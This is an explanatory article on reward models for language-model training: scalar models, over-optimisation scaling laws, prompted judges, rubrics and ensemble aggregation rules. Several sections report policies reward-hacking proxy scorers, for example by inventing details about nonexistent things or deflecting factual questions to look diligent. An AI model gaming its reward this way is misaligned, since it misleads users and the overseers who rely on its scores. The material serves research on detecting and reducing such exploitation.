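# Prompted judges and reward-model ensembles as alternatives to a single trained reward model

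## Scalar reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses so that training can push the language model towards high-scoring ones. Developers need one when they have no rule for telling a good response from a bad one, such as whether a summary is faithful or a piece of advice is helpful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem that lacks only a reward, which developers have to construct from data.

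The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), derives the reward from human choices. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a network called a scalar reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer by giving each one a single number. The language model in training (the policy) then learns to write responses that receive high numbers.

A scalar reward model's score only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised far enough against it gets high scores for poor responses. Researchers have proposed two ways to depend less on a single trained reward model. A developer can prompt a general-purpose language model to score responses, which is called using a prompted judge, or combine several scorers into an ensemble.

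### Learning a score from comparisons

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Developers remove the layer that turns the network's internal state into next-word probabilities and attach a "linear head" that turns that state into one number. Given a prompt x and a response y, the model outputs a score r(x, y).

The training data are comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A single ranking can provide many comparisons, since nine responses form 36 pairs.

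To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the algebra: write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, and the probability becomes

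P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no fixed zero.

Training adjusts the network until the observed choices become as probable as possible under this formula. For each comparison the loss is

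loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the adjustment is largest when the network scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one.

A reward model is fitted to noisy data. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and OpenAI's reward models trained on some groups of labellers predicted 69.6% of the choices made by a held-out group. Some errors are systematic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but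 the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. That model was biased towards longer summaries, and a policy can exploit such a bias to raise its reward by writing more.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires extra computation for every answer. Reinforcement learning updates the weights instead. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable in many small steps.

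Optimising against a reward model makes responses drift from those of the starting policy, and researchers measure the drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They sample responses from the optimised policy, divide each one's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the natural logarithm of the ratio, which gives a result in nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a simple case. If a developer keeps sampling from the starting policy until a response falls within a chosen subset, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability under the starting policy. Accepting only the best 1% of responses therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

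Best-of-n does something close to insisting on the top 1/n of responses, so its KL divergence should be near log n. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation uses each response's percentile u in the starting policy's score ranking, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of n such percentiles has density n·u^(n−1), while a single draw has density 1. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u over the largest of n draws, for which log u averages −1/n. This gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt.

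Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most pick the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. The gap is negligible when each response is so improbable that n samples rarely contain a duplicate, as is normal for long free-form text.

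In reinforcement learning, developers usually control the drift by subtracting a KL penalty from the score:

training reward = r(x, y) − c·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the starting policy and c sets the weight of the penalty. The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's responses, is c times the KL divergence. The summarisation team at OpenAI included this term to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

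Beirami and colleagues note that, under the policy that maximises this reward, each response's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/c), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller penalty therefore amplifies the reward model's errors. If the model overrates one bad response by two points, the error makes that response about seven times more probable relative to the others at c = 1, and almost 500 million times more probable at c = 0.1.

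Even a well-chosen penalty is not guaranteed to prevent over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the outcome depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If such errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from.

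### When the score rises and quality does not

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy gets high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer track what people want.

To measure over-optimisation, OpenAI's summarisation team trained a range of policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them, so labellers tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model rated lower.

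*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates over-optimisation with a small example. A policy has five possible outputs, and the reward model overrates two that are bad and rare. The average true reward starts at 0.31. Best-of-n sampling first raises it to about 0.68, because small samples seldom contain the overrated outputs. When n is large, nearly every sample contains one of them, which is then selected, and the true reward falls towards 0.10. Under an idealised version of regularised training, the true reward also rises, to about 0.67, and then falls to 0.40.

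### The gold-scorer experiment of 2022

Mapping this rise and fall for many reward models, at many distances from the starting policy, would take far more human labels than anyone wanted to pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold scorer, and treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. Because gold scores need no human labelling, they could score the responses with both models at every stage and plot both scores against the KL divergence.

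The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the gold score R of the starting policy to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α is the gain in gold score per unit of distance before any deterioration, and β is the rate at which that gain declines. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 4 nats, or roughly best-of-150, and by 16 nats the policy would be no better than at the start. For reinforcement learning, the gain per unit of distance falls only with the logarithm of d, and the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The reinforcement learning curve breaks down very close to the starting point,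 where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues link the coefficients α and β to different ways a proxy score fails under optimisation. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, which lowers α. Well-behaved noise alone never makes the gold score fall. It falls only when the policy produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. The researchers attribute β mainly to such failures outside the training data, and they found that it shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger.

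The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen from data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

The researchers also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Adding a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

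The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold scorer, but not any gap between the gold scorer's labels and what people intend, a limit the paper acknowledges. The paper also warns that reward models may correlate with one another, so a proxy could resemble a gold model more than it would resemble a human.

The design is still in use four years later, with newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and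 Rafailov (2026), the proxies were language models that write out their verdicts. Their 32-billion-parameter gold scorer matched the preferences implied by Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, so using a model as the gold scorer does not guarantee its quality.

Policies can over-optimise a proxy reward model even when it agrees closely with the gold scorer. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), one proxy agreed with the gold scorer on 95.2% of test pairs, and policies still over-optimised it.

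Policies can learn quite specific behaviours from a proxy reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two equally accurate proxies and checked the results with two gold scorers. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. Neither proxy checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and in at least 97% of test questions, policies trained on it invented details about things that do not exist. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected between 67% and 98% of factual questions.

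### The case for other scorers

A developer who keeps a single scalar model can collect more comparisons, but the improvement is modest. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law for the best gold score that a given amount of preference data can support, and tests it with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the gain by about 1.4.

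Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh responses as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reported less encouraging results for scalar models. When a proxy learned to predict an expert model's numerical scores, each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that learned from the expert's full written feedback was less prone to over-optimisation.

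The argument for prompted judges and ensembles starts from these limits and consists of four claims.

1. A prompted judge ranks responses about as well as a trained scalar model. A developer could then have a usable scorer without first collecting preference data, and could change what it rewards by editing the prompt.

2. Different scorers err on different responses. A reward model's mistakes depend on its data, its starting weights and the accidents of its training, so a scorer with another history should have other blind spots.

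3. Combining scorers therefore removes errors that a policy would exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give the reasoning for the most cautious kind of ensemble, which counts only the lowest score that any member gives. A bad response can then score well only if every member overrates it, and one member that does not is enough to protect the whole.

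4. Disagreement among the scorers, or a held-out scorer, reveals the errors that remain. If some members rate a response highly and others do not, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer can penalise the response or send it to a person. A held-out scorer plays no part in training, so the policy never learns to please it. Lambert reproduces an early example in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each part. A policy trained against one of the two models raised both scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other.

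## How a prompt is turned into a score

Unlike a scalar reward model, a prompted judge keeps the last layer of an ordinary language model, which outputs probabilities for the next token. A developer therefore has to choose how to get a score from it, and the choice affects how finely the judge separates similar responses and how much computation each score takes.

### Asking for a number

The simplest prompt describes the task, shows the user's request and the response, and asks for a score on a stated scale. Researchers call this pointwise scoring because the judge is given one response at a time. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt that asks for "a number from 1 to 10 (and nothing else)". Prompts usually also explain what the numbers mean. The one in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization*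 (2025) describes every point on its scale, from 0 (unrelated to a reference answer) to 4 (completely accurate).

Whole-number scores distinguish poorly between responses. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early method for judging summaries and dialogue, reports that one digit often dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Its judges usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many responses tied. Some developers try to prevent ties through the wording of the prompt. The prompt in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) tells GPT-4o to score two responses in steps of 0.25 and never to give them the same score. This forces the judge to pick one response but gives it no better basis for choosing.

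A longer scale does not reliably help either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) scored pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which response in each pair is better. GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and in 20% on a 99-point scale. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the share of ties fell from 35% to 24%. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and small open model, and each scale was best in at least one combination.

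### The expected score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. At the point where the score should appear, a developer can read off the probabilities of the score tokens, rescale them to sum to one and take the average:

expected score = Σ s·p(s)

Suppose a judge gives two responses these probabilities:

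| | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 |

For A the sum is 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1, and for B it is 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.4 = 7.4. If a developer keeps only the most likely score for each, A and B tie at 7. Drawing each score at random from the judge's probabilities gives a tie 42% of the time, a higher score for B 40% of the time and a higher score for A 18% of the time.

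Some commercial models do not provide token probabilities. GPT-4 did not when Liu, Iter and colleagues used it, so they sampled each score 20 times and averaged the results. This works, but it requires generating 20 times as many scores and adds some noise. For A and B, the true gap is 0.3, and the gap between their averages has a standard error of about 0.19, so the averages would rank the two in the wrong order about one time in twenty.

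The expected score carries information that the most likely score leaves out. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two across four judges, two benchmarks and several prompt formats, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With pointwise scoring and no written reasoning, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The most direct evidence is that when two responses tied on the most likely score, the expected score picked the better one 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

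The same researchers got slightly better results by also subtracting a measure of how far the judge's probabilities spread below the average. In the example, this lowers A's score by 0.50, because A has some chance of being a 6, and B's by 0.31, so the gap grows from 0.3 to about 0.5.

Written reasoning complicates all this. Once a judge has written that a response deserves a 7, nearly all the probability falls on 7, and the expected score is hardly finer than the integer. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation first, the standard deviation of its scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In principle the developer should average over every explanation R that the judge might have written:

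p(s) = Σ p(s|R)·p(R)

*G-VEval* (2024), a method for scoring image and video captions, gives this formula but uses a single explanation because the expected score barely varied between explanations. Sampling several explanations has had mixed results. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, got a small gain in accuracy by averaging over five. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that averaging over several made their judge agree less with people.

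### Why reinforcement learning needs the finer signal

When several responses tie for the top score, best-of-n sampling can pick one at random, with little loss if they really are equally good. Ties are a bigger problem for reinforcement learning, which learns from differences between scores and so gets no training signal from a tie.

The effect is plainest in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm rescales each reward against the rest of the group:

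rescaled reward = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. In a group of eight, for example, four might be like response A and four like response B. With integer scores, all eight get 7, every difference from the mean is zero, and the judge's eight evaluations have no effect on the policy. With expected scores, the mean is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the four B responses get +1 and the four A responses get −1. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with GRPO in groups of eight. Its judges scored from 0 to 9, and it used the expected score to get what it calls a more discriminative reward.

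The finer signal can also amplify noise. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so a difference of 0.003 between the two halves of the group would produce the same +1 and −1 as a difference of 0.3. If all eight responses are equally good, small arbitrary differences in the judge's probabilities determine which of them the policy learns to repeat. Integer scores would have hidden many of those differences.

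### Comparing two responses

A judge can also compare two responses instead of scoring each separately. Lee and colleagues ended their prompt with "Preferred Response=" and read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". Because the order of the responses affects the result, they ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, and averaged the probabilities. If a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%. This correction matters most for weak judges. The smallest of their three models chose the same position both times in 56% of cases.

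Some training methods can use such verdicts without producing a score. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only a preferred and a rejected response. Their judge compared two fresh responses from the policy in both orders, and they dropped the pair if the two verdicts favoured different responses.

GRPO does need a number for each response. Liu, Yu and colleagues used its win rate within the group:

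reward = number of other responses it beats / (G − 1), for a group of G responses

In a group of four, a response that beats two of the other three gets a score of 0.67. The average win rate in any group is one half regardless of the responses' quality, so the training reward cannot be used to measure whether the policy is improving. The researchers tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

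Win rates require many judge calls. A group of G responses contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes G(G − 1) calls. A group of 8 needs 56 calls, compared with 8 for pointwise scoring. A group of 16 needs 240, compared with 16, so doubling the group size roughly quadruples the number of pairwise calls. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware, and they ran no larger pairwise experiments for that reason.

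Comparing responses with a fixed set of reference responses, rather than with each other, keeps the number of judge calls from growing quadratically. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) describes a judge that compares each summary with five synthetic ones, each representing one score from 1 to 5. The judge answers "Worse", "Better" or "Similar" for each comparison, and the final score is a weighted average of the five scores. This takes five calls per response, regardless of the size of the group.

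Comparing responses in pairs is worthwhile only with some judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o was more accurate when it ranked pairs than when it scored responses separately, while smaller models were often more accurate with separate scores.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question with a list of narrower ones. For each criterion i the judge decides whether the response meets it (cᵢ = 1) or not (cᵢ = 0), and the developer sets a weight wᵢ:

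score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A rubric for a question about a painkiller might give 5 points for the correct maximum dose, 3 for a warning about alcohol and 2 for plain language. An answer that gets the dose right in plain language but leaves out the warning scores 7 out of 10. A rubric with only a few criteria allows few distinct scores, so two quite different answers can tie.

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) prompts GPT-4o with a list of criteria worth one point each, such as relevance to the question, and has it return the total followed by a short explanation. The judge doesn't have to state which points it awarded, so nobody can check the sum. If the prompt instead requires a separate verdict on each criterion, code can add up the points and a person can see which criteria the response failed.

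Developers can write one rubric for a whole category of prompts or a new one for each prompt. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, wrote rubrics for each part of RewardBench. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the rubrics raised accuracy on safety questions from 84.2% to 95.3%, more than any other change they tried, but raised accuracy on reasoning questions only from 77.1% to 78.5%. The researchers think the rubrics helped with safety because judging safety means applying a policy, which a checklist can spell out.

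Liu, Yu and colleagues had a strong model write a rubric for each instruction and gave it to a weaker judge. The rubrics raised the weaker judge's agreement with the strong model from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the weaker judge had already been fine-tuned on the strong model's scores, they raised agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7, and policies trained against the fine-tuned judge still learned to exploit it.

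### Fitting the weights to data

The weights in a rubric are the developer's opinion. Go and colleagues learned them from human choices instead, in a method they call compositional preference models. A prompted language model scores each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and whether the response gives enough detail. The response's length is a fourteenth feature. After rescaling every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to a dataset of comparisons:

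P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(Σ λᵢ·[rᵢ(y₁) − rᵢ(y₂)])

Here rᵢ is the score on feature i and λᵢ is its fitted weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a weighted sum of 14 features in place of a neural network's output.

In one of their examples, a user asks about the history of the Mona Lisa. One answer places it in the Louvre and attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci, and the other names a painter who does not exist. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the correct answer scores 1.41 higher on factuality. Multiplied by factuality's weight of 0.187, that difference adds 0.26 to the correct answer's overall lead. Helpfulness adds another 0.26, readability and attention to context add 0.12 each, and detail adds nothing because the answers tie. The total lead across these five features is 0.76, which corresponds to a 68% chance that a person would prefer the correct answer.

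Each feature score is an integer, but a weighted sum of 14 of them can take many more than ten values, so the method gets a fine-grained score without using token probabilities.

Go and colleagues tested whether the method resists over-optimisation by repeating the gold-scorer experiment with best-of-n sampling. They built a scalar model and a compositional one from the same 3-billion-parameter language model and used each to select the best of n responses, with n up to 256. They then measured how closely each model's average score tracked the gold scorer's as n grew, using a correlation that equals 1 when both rank the values of n identically. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the correlation was 0.93 for the compositional model and 0.67 for the scalar one. On a dataset of forum answers, it was 0.93 for the compositional model and 0.06 for the scalar one.

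Each scorer also picked the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random response from the same 16. On the conversation data, the compositional model's pick won 74.2% of the time and the scalar model's won 58.8%. On the forum data, the difference between their win rates was within the margin of error.

It is less clear that splitting the judgement into features produced the gain. A prompted judge won 70.7% of the time when it scored only helpfulness, 75.4% with six features and 74.2% with all fourteen, with standard errors of about three points. Most of the advantage over the scalar model therefore came from prompting a general-purpose model rather than from adding features. The scalar model was also trained on little data, at most 20,000 comparisons. A scalar model that others trained on a much larger dataset won 82.9% of the time, about the same as the 81.0% that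 the compositional method reached with GPT-3.5.

The fitted weights are hard to interpret. Helpfulness had the largest of the fourteen weights with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but the ninth largest with the smaller model. Readability had a positive weight for one judge and a negative weight for the other. Many features are correlated, so the regression can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions much. Length had a positive weight for both judges, so the regression can pick up the familiar bias towards longer answers, though here a developer can see the bias in the weights and remove it.

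### Where one kind of scorer ends and another begins

An off-the-shelf judge has not been trained on the preferences it is supposed to apply, so everything specific to the task is in the prompt. Generative and scalar reward models have both had that training, but only the generative model can still answer in text.

Raychev and colleagues trained two types of generative reward model. "Answer-only" models output A or B immediately and learned from examples of correct verdicts. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning first and learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final verdict. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter thinking model's agreement with the gold scorer's verdicts from 60.0% to 83.2%.

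An answer-only model is more like a scalar model than it looks. A language model computes each token's probability from a linear function of its last internal state, so the log-odds of "A" over "B" are also a linear function of that state, like the output of a scalar model's head. But the answer-only model starts with a function learned from ordinary text, and its input includes an instruction as well as the responses. A scalar model's head is trained from scratch on comparisons alone.

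### A judge that trains a scalar model

*Constitutional AI*, the Anthropic project that introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), is harder to classify because it used a prompted judge to produce training data for a scalar reward model. Bai and colleagues wanted a harmless assistant without collecting human labels for harm. They showed a language model pairs of responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, presenting each pair as a multiple-choice question. Each question included a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, such as choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. They used the model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" as labels. They then trained the reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained the policy against it.

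The labels are probabilities, so the usual loss needs a small change. If the judge gives response A a probability p of being better, and Δ is the scalar model's score for A minus its score for B, then

loss = −p·log σ(Δ) − (1 − p)·log σ(−Δ).

The loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, which means the gap Δ equals log(p/(1 − p)). This gap is 0.4 points for a label of 0.6 and 4.6 points for a label of 0.99. For a label of exactly 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clipped them to the range 0.4 to 0.6. Without this limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

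By the definitions above, the scorer in *Constitutional AI* is a scalar reward model. The prompted judge only labels data, and does so before reinforcement learning begins. The policy can exploit any mistakes the scalar model learned from the judge's labels, as well as any it makes on its own. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers.

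Lee and colleagues at Google tried two ways of using a prompted judge. In the standard one, as in *Constitutional AI*, the judge labelled comparisons, and a scalar model trained on those labels supplied the reward. In the other, which they call direct RLAIF, the judge supplied the reward without a scalar model. It scored each response from 1 to 10 while the policy trained, and the expected score was rescaled to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, responses A and B would get about 0.36 and 0.42.

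One argument for using a prompted judge is that a scalar reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those in the model's training data. A judge that was never trained on the policy's responses does not depend on them in this way, although unusual text may still mislead it.

With AI judges of the same size, human evaluators preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from the standard method 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF benefited from avoiding staleness and from using the judge's scores directly instead of a scalar model's approximation of them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The methods also used the judge differently, since the standard method had it compare pairs of summaries and direct RLAIF had it score one summary at a time.

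The standard arrangement takes less computation when the judge is large, because the judge labels the data only once, whereas a direct judge has to score every response the policy produces. Lee and colleagues used their smallest model as the direct judge to save computation. Liu, Yu and colleagues, whose judges wrote out their reasoning, set aside as many machines for the judge as for training the policy.

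### What a new prompt can change

How much work it takes to change what a scorer rewards depends on how much of it is in the prompt.

| Reward comes from | To reward something new, a developer must |
|---|---|
| A prompted judge's own score | Edit the prompt |
| A rubric | Add a criterion or change a weight |
| A compositional preference model | Write a prompt for the new feature, score the comparisons on it and refit the weights |
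| A scalar model trained on a judge's labels | Edit the prompt, label the comparisons again and retrain the model |
| A scalar model trained on human labels | Collect new comparisons and retrain the model |

Refitting a compositional model takes little data. Go and colleagues found that models fitted to separate samples gave consistent scores once each sample had more than about 500 comparisons. Revising the principles in *Constitutional AI* took more steps. When its policies became too harsh, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and behaviour seemed to improve, but the new wording could affect the policy only through new labels and a newly trained scalar model. A generative reward model falls in between. It accepts new instructions, but it was trained under particular ones, and a new instruction may not override that training.

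The effect of editing a prompt on a judge's accuracy is hard to predict. When Lee and colleagues replaced a short instruction with a detailed one, the judge's agreement with people rose from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries but fell from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt cut agreement to 69.8%. In contrast, Jayarao and colleagues found that seven examples raised their 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy by 4.5 points, but took about eight times the computation. Turning on the model's reasoning mode added 10.5 points for less than twice the computation.

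A prompt also cannot do everything that training does. In the rubric experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning the judge on the strong model's scores raised agreement from 41.7 to 87.8. Giving the judge a rubric for every instruction instead of fine-tuning it closed only about 40% of that gap.

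## Rules for combining several scorers

An ensemble gives each response several scores, but a training algorithm needs a single score. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines them. The common rules all give the same result when the members' scores are identical, so the choice of rule matters only for responses that the members score differently.

Write r₁ to r_k for the scores that k members give a response, m for their mean, and v for their variance, (1/k)·Σ(rᵢ − m)². The main rules are:

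- **Mean:** m
- **Median:** the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores if k is even
- **Minimum**, or worst case: the lowest score
- **Mean minus variance:** m − λ·v, where the developer chooses λ
- **Mean minus standard deviation:** m − β·√v, often with β = 1
- **Majority vote:** each member votes for the response it scores highest, and the response with the most votes wins

### Five members and three responses

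Suppose five scalar reward models score three responses to the same prompt:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Response C | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

A is a decent answer, and the members agree about it. B is worse, but member 1 overrates it by more than two points. C is poor, and all five members overrate it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports real cases like B and C from reward models trained on conversations with an assistant. One member gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, and every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user.

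The rules combine the scores as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.998 | 0.79 | 1.996 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.29 | 1.91 |
| Votes, A against B | 4 | 1 | |
| Votes, all three | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Every rule except the mean picks A over B. The variance penalty subtracts half the variance from the mean. B's scores differ from their mean of 1.2 by 1.8, −0.4, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. The squares of these differences average 0.82, so the penalty lowers B's score to 0.79. A's variance is only 0.004, so the penalty lowers its score by just 0.002.

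When C is also available, every rule picks it. The members agree about C almost as closely as about A, so a penalty for disagreement barely lowers its score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the members share.

### What each rule assumes about errors

The mean works best when the members' errors are independent and average out to zero. The typical error of the mean then shrinks with the square root of k, so the mean of five members has about 45% of the typical error of one. But an error in one member's score still shifts the mean by 1/k of its size. Member 1 scores B 2.25 points above the other four members' average of 0.75, which raises the mean by 0.45. A policy that could keep raising member 1's score could therefore keep raising the mean. For this reason, Coste and colleagues do not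 count the mean as a conservative rule.

The median can withstand errors of any size as long as fewer than half of the members make them. B's median would still be 0.8 if member 1 scored it at 300. But if three of the five members overrate a response, the median is one of the inflated scores. The median also makes less use of accurate members, so its typical error is about 20% larger than the mean's when the five members' errors are independent and normally distributed.

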